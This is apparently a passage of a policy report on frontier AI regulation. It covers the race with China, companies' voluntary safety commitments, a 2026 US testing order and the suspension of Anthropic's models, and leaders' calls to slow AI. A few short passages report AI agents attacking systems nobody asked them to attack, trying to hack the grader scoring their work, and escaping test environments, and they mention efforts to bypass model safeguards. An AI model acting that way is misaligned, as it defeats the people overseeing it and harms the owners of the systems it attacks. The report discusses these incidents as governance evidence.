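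How much a law would shrink the American lead over China depends on how much it slows American developers. If the United States leads by g months, and a law slows American progress by a fraction r while China continues at the old American pace, the lead lasts g / r months. With a lead of three months, a law that slowed progress by 1% would take 25 years to use it up, and one that slowed progress by 10% would take two and a half years. A six-month halt to all American progress would use it up after three months. These percentages are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how much laws such as SB 53 slow developers down. But publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents are unlikely to slow a large company by anything near 10%, and American companies have kept releasing new frontier models since SB 53 took effect in January. The argument from China is therefore weak against disclosure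 rules and much stronger against a unilateral pause. Even a pause would shrink the lead a little less than the argument implies, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down too.

China already regulates AI, so the claim that it would not follow is only partly right. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and services that could shape public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, earlier than the EU. These rules mostly protect the state's control over information and include no close equivalent of SB 53's duty to plan for catastrophic risks. But they require a government check before some services are released, which American critics of regulation say would be ruinous in a race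 with China.

China also may not be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not moved to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led project would require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They think that the United States could provoke such a race by racing alone, and that a race would raise the risk of war and of losing control of AI.

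People who believe the US and China are racing to build AGI can reasonably reply that China's plans could change. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize AGI's importance. A government can change its plans faster than Congress can repeal a law. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. These are good reasons to watch China closely and to write laws that Congress can revise quickly, but they don't show that reporting accidents would make the US lose the race.

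Abiri argues that the closeness of the race is a reason to regulate, because if a lead disappears within months, it is foolish to give up lasting safeguards for it. He is right about the value of the lead, but if capabilities spread that fast, American safeguards against misuse also work for only a few months, until somebody else releases a model that can do the same things. A rule that keeps terrorists from getting help with a weapon therefore depends more on China's cooperation than a rule that keeps an American laboratory from losing control of its own model does. Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow innovation comes largely from environmental rules, which he credits with creating Tesla and BYD, the Chinese electric car company. Both companies also received a great deal of government support, so they are weaker evidence than he suggests.

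Another test of the argument is whether the people who use it want China to adopt the same rules. In spring 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading on the American side. At about the same time Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. Someone with that view would be satisfied with China matching American rules only if it did so on American terms. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, the head of the American Edge Project accused politicians like him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. It is inconsistent to oppose a rule because China won't follow it and also attack people for asking China to follow it.

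### How companies promoted the race

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces where the story of the race came from and how technology companies have used it since 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its sources include newspaper advertisements, company papers and testimony to Congress. Liu also wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the study and adds interviews with specialists on China.

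People have used the race with China to argue for very different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (then Facebook), told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese companies. Two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win favour with the Chinese government. The data company Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir used China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. Under President Biden, people who feared that China would reach AGI first helped bring about controls on chip exports. Under President Trump, officials cited the race as a reason to cut rules at home, and his adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

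Opponents of SB 1047 also used the argument from China. The venture capital firm a16z paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's public case about evidence and marginal risk did not depend on this claim.

The study follows prominent examples and does not count how often companies mentioned China or argued against rules without mentioning it. It can show who gained from the story, but not that lawmakers would have voted differently without it. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's export controls. Liu includes those think tanks in her account, which makes it more credible. She also accepts that some people who tell the story believe it.

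### OpenAI in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI is a good case for the intent criteria because it first supported and then opposed nearly the same measure. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a model. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. OpenAI cited China in support of every proposal in that submission, including looser copyright rules for training data, and Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of the country.

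Lamb and Mattila's question about interest doesn't help much here, because OpenAI had a financial stake in both years, and licensing would have suited it in 2023, when it had few rivals. Their question about behaviour is more revealing. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, so even then the company's support for strict rules was weaker than it sounded.

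OpenAI has no history of denying the risks, and in 2023 Altman signed a public warning about extinction. But Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

Lamb and Mattila also ask how many separate objections a speaker piles up. OpenAI's 2025 submission did the reverse, giving one reason for everything the company wanted. A lobbyist who knows the audience might well do this, and the submission came from people whose job is to influence policy. OpenAI does better on ambiguity because it said what it would accept instead, although nothing in its offer was binding.

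Chinese models were well behind American ones in 2023, but DeepSeek's R1 had come close by early 2025, so the change of mind about licensing could also have been sincere. Concern about national advantage wasn't new at OpenAI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds what it calls "AI nationalism" in Altman's testimony from when he was asking for licences.

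On Lamb and Mattila's scale, it is highly likely that OpenAI emphasised China in 2025 because the Trump administration would respond to it. The evidence that the company misled anyone about its own beliefs is much weaker. The 2017 episode suggests that it did, but this rests on one official's opinion. OpenAI could also have believed what it said about China in 2025 and been wrong that requiring a licence would make the US lose the race.

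## Voluntary commitments and the US testing order of 2026

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws and offered voluntary cooperation in return. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise about safety that no law enforces. AI companies had by then been making such promises to governments for almost two years. Opponents of a law can cite these promises as a reason not to pass it, as tobacco companies did with their advertising codes. Whether that is a good reason depends on how well companies keep their promises and on what happens to a company that declines to make them or stops keeping them.

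### What the companies promised and what they did

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and can't do, and pay for research on social risks and on problems such as cancer. The commitments were written as a stopgap, which the companies intended to keep until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

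Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 indicators, and Apple did worst, with four, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

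These scores could be too low, because a company may keep a promise without publishing the evidence, which is sensible for some security measures. They could also be too high. Companies that make no image or audio models could pass the four labelling indicators automatically, which is worth up to 13 percentage points. Every company passed the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to attract customers. The scores therefore can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did.

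Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 published no evidence for any of the three indicators. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores it reports average 17%. Some of the 11 develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. This doesn't explain Meta's score, because Meta develops frontier models, although it has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download.

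At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, to publish safety frameworks. These are company policies that list dangerous abilities to test for and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings under these policies, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

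*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers, from the risk management group SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. They also scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, and another team might weight the criteria differently.

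The most useful figure avoids part of this problem by comparing companies with each other. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors needs no scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

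Many of the promises are also so vague that they are hard to break. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", so readers can't tell what a company will do or, afterwards, whether it kept its word.

### Promises that companies weakened

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, compares this with the later wording. Anthropic now says it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company described the new policy as more realistic about what one company can do alone. It also dropped a commitment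 to delete model weights in some circumstances. Anthropic announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments in general, but didn't mention that one.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that outside observers called Anthropic's revision a significant weakening, and that the company made it without consulting safety researchers, government bodies or the people affected. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if a close rival would release an equally dangerous model next month, pausing alone would protect the public for only a month. But the revised promise lapses when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

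Stelling and colleagues found that several other companies have also built competition into their frameworks, by measuring a model's risk relative to what rivals have already released. Each company can then justify a release by pointing to another company's, and standards can fall without any company deciding to lower them. They also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes.

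### How the testing order came about

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US government test their models before release, through a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The James Madison Institute, which argues for voluntary testing over mandates, notes that many other leading laboratories later did the same. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House began drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity.

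President Trump planned to sign the testing order on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the signing a few hours before. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the president's adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor.

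The testing in the draft was voluntary, so the people who got it postponed can't have objected that it was compulsory. They may have thought it would become so, and events soon gave that view some support. But someone who opposes laws because voluntary measures are enough, and then also opposes the voluntary measure, is in effect arguing for no measure.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the earlier version, except that the government would get access to a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which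 models to cover. In the same period, officials had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

The order is narrower than the companies' own frameworks, since its tests concern only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control.

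### Why critics call it licensing

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

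The government feared that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check its account because the government never published its evidence.

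The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic said it would let federal authorities review its frontier models before release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

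On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched a rival lose its best models will treat a request as an instruction. The Center leans Democratic, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. Critics cited by the Internet Governance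 Project (2026) add a commercial reason: large customers might refuse to buy a model that had not passed federal review.

The label fits June 2026 well, but whether it describes a lasting system is less certain. The government has forced only one company to withdraw models, and that company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI. In some ways the arrangement is worse for companies than licensing, since an ordinary licensing law sets criteria, time limits and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of a licensing regime for this reason.

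### What the government has not disclosed

Officials finished the framework on time but have not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

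The public therefore doesn't know which abilities bring a model under the framework, when the 30 days start, or what happens if they run out before officials have finished. It also doesn't know how the government chose the roughly 100 organisations with early access, or how a company could appeal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that it is unclear whether a company may share a model with other governments. This could affect safety testing abroad, since the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its launch.

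Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help hackers. But in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that encryption export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She also cites reports that, days after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

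### Do voluntary measures justify waiting for a law?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary measures. Companies were letting the government test their models in 2024, and no federal law requires this even now. Officials designed the 2026 framework in under two months, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and has since postponed its largest set of duties. Companies also know their own systems better than legislators do. If a test proves useless, they can drop it without waiting for a law to change.

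Voluntary practice can also become law. The table shows how far this has happened.

| Practice | Voluntary start | Binding rule by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Company policies from 2023, then the Seoul promise of 2024 | California's SB 53; the EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | White House promise, 2023 | The EU AI Act |
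| Testing by outsiders | White House promise, 2023 | SB 53, but companies need only describe how they use outside assessors |
| Government access before release | Agreements with the US government, 2024 | No federal statute |

The first row is the clearest success. Legislators could require frameworks in 2025 partly because a dozen companies had already written one, which made it hard to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. Labelling is weaker evidence, since the European Commission proposed transparency rules for AI-generated content in 2021, before the White House promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes a similar case for the testing order, arguing that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

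But a law built on voluntary practice can have the same faults. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less and make their frameworks vaguer. The law sets few minimum standards to prevent this.

Companies that broke the 2023 promises faced no penalty, and the White House set up no system for checking compliance. Wang and colleagues' scores are uneven, as one would expect without penalties or checks. Each of the six Frontier Model Forum members published evidence for at least two thirds of the indicators, but seven of the other ten companies did so for fewer than half. Competition clearly weakened Anthropic's promise to pause, but it can also lead companies to make stronger commitments. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Sam Altman then committed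 OpenAI to the same step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

It is harder to show that promises relieve the pressure for laws. Congress has passed no frontier AI law since 2023, but it might not have passed one anyway. Supporters of regulation have cited the promises too, as Wiener did in defending SB 1047. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the testing order, so the order did not end their interest in legislation. Some lawyers also think recent accidents have strengthened the case for laws. After several AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting.

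The events of June weaken the case for waiting in a way neither side had emphasised. Even without a law, the government used compulsion when it became alarmed, but it did so through export controls that Congress had not written for this purpose, and with no published standard. Anthropic, which had just lost its two best models, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, urged the G20 countries to rely on existing laws before writing new ones for AI (TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*). The June order shows that relying on existing laws can mean compulsion without a published standard.

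Voluntary measures are a good reason to postpone a law for a year or two if somebody publishes the results and uses them to write the law. The Seoul frameworks came close to meeting this condition, but the 2026 framework does not, because its rules and results are secret and legislators can't learn from them.

### Will better technology make rules unnecessary?

Some people think rules can wait because technical progress will make AI safe. The most optimistic of them expect more capable models to follow instructions more reliably, resist misuse and help researchers solve the remaining safety problems. The testing order contains a milder version of this argument, in which the government relies on AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

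Anthropic said in June that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them across the board. It called the safeguards much more effective than those of any earlier model. But it said that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any company today, and that somebody will probably find such a method eventually.

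In the worked example about waiting, a law costs 10 and prevents a 10% chance of a harm of 1,000, so it is worth 100 on average. If there is a probability s that a technical solution will remove the danger in time anyway, the law is worth 100(1 − s), which is less than its cost only when s is above 90%. Someone who is 70% sure of such a solution should still want the law, because it would be worth 30. If the law would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold drops to 80%. The threshold would also be lower if the law slowed down safety research, and anyone who believes that should say which requirement would slow it down.

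Few people working on the problem claim that much confidence about loss of control. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its alignment methods hold up, said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stelling and colleagues found that where companies' frameworks should describe precautions against losing control, they mostly describe open research questions.

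Every company that needs a solution must also adopt it. Wang and colleagues looked for ordinary security practices that protect model weights, such as restricting access to the staff who need it, and found that 11 of 16 companies had published no evidence of using them. Rules can close gaps in adoption even when the technology already works well, as seat belt laws did.

An AI system that finds software flaws helps defenders only if they can use it and install the repairs before attackers get an equally good one. The 30-day window and the early access for trusted partners are supposed to give defenders that head start. The technical solution therefore depends on a rule about who gets the model first, and under the June order a company can decline to follow it.

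## Two warnings from AI leaders, in 2023 and 2026

Leaders of frontier AI companies have twice joined in warning the public about the technology they sell. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported it. Many replies to both warnings questioned the leaders' motives. In 2026 some people also replied that nobody can slow AI down.

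### What the leaders asked for

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the 2023 statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers also signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement mentioned no law, agency or deadline, which made it easy to sign. Strictly speaking, nobody could make a delay argument against it, because it proposed no specific measure to delay.

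Amodei's essay was much more specific, and he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the grader scoring their work. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

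Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as banks sometimes give their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and its controls on chip exports.

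Amodei also made a delay argument about 2023. He wrote that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak to learn from, and that it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the argument that it is too early to act, and he makes it better than most people do because he explains what has changed. Researchers now have something to study because models act as agents and can deceive and cheat. But he was mainly thinking of technical research. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which requires a capable model.

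### Hype, business and distraction

Some critics called the 2023 warnings hype. An executive who says that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which investors may like to hear. In the AlgorithmWatch article, Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear industry, which really can cause catastrophes, has always played them down. The appeal to investors may explain what some executives gained from signing, but not why Hinton, who had just left Google, or Bengio, a university professor, signed the same sentence. Many of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey also took the possibility seriously. If "hype" means that the risk is negligible, the criticism is a form of denial, and listing who benefits from the warning doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

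The charge that the warnings served the signers' business has more support, since OpenAI was lobbying against strict EU rules at the time. Kayser-Bril adds that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause observed the pause. Musk, who signed it, launched xAI that year. Kayser-Bril compares this with 2013, when, by his account, Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imagined transport system, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California.

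Kayser-Bril mainly argues that talk of extinction delayed rules on harms that AI already causes. In early 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information, and the EU was negotiating a law that threatened companies' profits. Talk of extinction made these harms look small and suggested that only the people who built the systems could control them. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May statement in a speech and seconds later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. He thinks executives are more likely to have noticed that the story worked than to have had a secret plan, since politicians and journalists probably found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

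In their 2025 paper on anti-regulatory AI, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge describe another route to the same result, which would work even if the public stayed interested in present harms. When companies design the safety tests and practices themselves, legislators start discussing the companies' voluntary standards instead of writing their own rules. SB 53 is a partial example, because it requires large developers to follow safety plans whose content they largely choose.

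Parts of Kayser-Bril's history are weak. For example, he writes that US government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But that year's White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines could leave humans extinct, though it concluded that the worry should have little effect on current policy. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, including its high-risk duties, three months after von der Leyen's speech, and the Commission did not propose postponing those duties until more than two years after the speech.

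The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is good evidence about the public's short-term reactions but weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril, who is writing about politicians and journalists. Members of parliament have limited time for AI, and a survey can't show how extinction warnings change the way they spend it.

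Part of the dispute goes away when each side names a measure. Someone who cites extinction to put off the AI Act's rules on hiring software is arguing for delaying those rules, and someone who cites biased hiring software to put off licences for frontier models is arguing for delaying licences. Both can happen in the same year. The 2023 statement is not itself an argument for delay, because it called for adding a priority without naming one to drop. The critics therefore need examples of officials or lobbyists who used extinction against a particular rule. Von der Leyen's speech comes close, although she praised voluntary rules without opposing the AI Act. Zoe Lofgren's letter to Scott Wiener is a clearer example in the other direction, since it used present harms as an argument against SB 1047.

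Naming the measure can't settle whether the two kinds of rule compete for time and money. Some rules avoid the conflict, such as a duty to report serious incidents, which could cover both a discriminatory lending system and an agent that attacks a hospital's network.

### The replies of September 2026

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters at President Donald Trump's golf course in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. According to Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026), he replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He said the government could put up guardrails, but blamed "very negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he gave no specifics about possible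 rules.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed some safety measures. But he said the same day that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that any action had "got to be done right" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later, he said that companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

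Chinese officials and state media mostly objected to what Amodei had written about China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate but called the proposal an attempt to keep control of the market. One of its analysts said that testing and audit rules would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders. In another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

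| Speaker | Reply | Family of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The United States must keep its lead over China. | Someone else first |
| | The warnings are about things that won't happen. | Denial |
| Johnson | A moratorium would hand China the advantage. | Someone else first |
| | Companies can regulate themselves. | Small steps suffice |
| | Congress must not rush, because it has to get this right. | Action costs too much (only perfect rules) |
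| Analysts in Global Times | Testing and audits would hurt newcomers most. | Action costs too much |
| | No company will really slow down. | It cannot be done |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Fear-mongering and confrontation harm global governance. | None of the five; an objection to Amodei's view of China |

Johnson spent much of his reply on a moratorium, which other people want but Amodei had not proposed. His views were closer to Amodei's actual proposals than they sounded. He told reporters that AI needed independent auditors and transparency from developers, which is similar to Amodei's first step. He also thought Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another", although he rejected an international agency.

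They disagreed about the second step. Johnson said that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and should slow down if they wanted to. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Without that support, a company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't.

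The Chinese complaint was partly fair. Amodei wanted any slowdown by democracies to preserve the American lead, as Chen (2026) notes in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, and a government has little reason to join an agreement on those terms. But Trump and Johnson said the United States couldn't slow down because of China, while Global Times' analysts said American companies wouldn't slow down anyway. If each side uses the other's expected behaviour as a reason not to negotiate, neither will find out whether an agreement is possible.

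Critics in both countries also pointed to Anthropic's finances. Global Times noted that the essay appeared a day after news of the company's plans to go public, and that Anthropic had committed to buying over $100 billion of computing from Amazon alone. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning that competition and shouldn't be trusted to set its pace.

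The timing has another explanation, since two Anthropic researchers had publicly warned of extinction in the week before the essay. A company can also consistently ask for a joint limit and keep going until there is one. Whether the charge of capture holds depends on which step the critic means. A limit on the speed of progress could freeze the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic near the top, but requiring outside evaluators at the frontier companies would cost a small start-up nothing unless the rule also covered start-ups. Karpf's objection leads to a different conclusion from Sacks's. Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself, so his distrust of Amodei is a reason for governments to write the rules.

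### Can anybody slow AI down?

People can argue in good faith that AI cannot be stopped. Many companies in several countries can build capable models, and the number is growing. Models are easy to copy, since the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A country that agreed to stop would also have to trust its rivals, because no government can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model or that none of its military bases hides a data centre. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the use of extinction probabilities in policy, have argued for similar reasons that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to stop capable models from spreading.

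Katja Grace answered an earlier version of the argument in her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed technologies that societies had held back despite their likely value, such as human cloning, nuclear power and some genetic engineering. These cases show that competition doesn't force every useful technology into existence. The comparisons are imperfect, though, because a power station can't be copied the way software can, and governments never thought human cloning would decide a war.

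The most detailed reply since then is Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. He describes a halt in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit and inspect each other. People could keep using existing models. He argues that this is possible now because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing is in relatively few large data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other.

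Barnett then lists 15 developments that could take this option away and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need less computing; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can run and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less cooperative or more divided world |
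| Possible | Cheating on chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they clarify the argument about inevitability. People who call restraint impossible often mean that governments won't agree to inspections or that the companies are too powerful. Barnett puts both obstacles in the last row. The changes he thinks governments could almost never undo are technical, and some haven't happened yet.

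Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A thousandfold improvement would take about 6.3 years at the slow rate (3^6.3 ≈ 1,000) and 1.7 years at the fast one, and a model that needs 10,000 chips today would then need ten. Inspectors could not find every group of ten chips, so a limit based on computing would eventually stop working unless governments also slowed research into more efficient training.

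The argument is therefore a serious objection to a permanent worldwide halt, but Barnett acknowledges that laws based on liability or reporting don't need all this monitoring.

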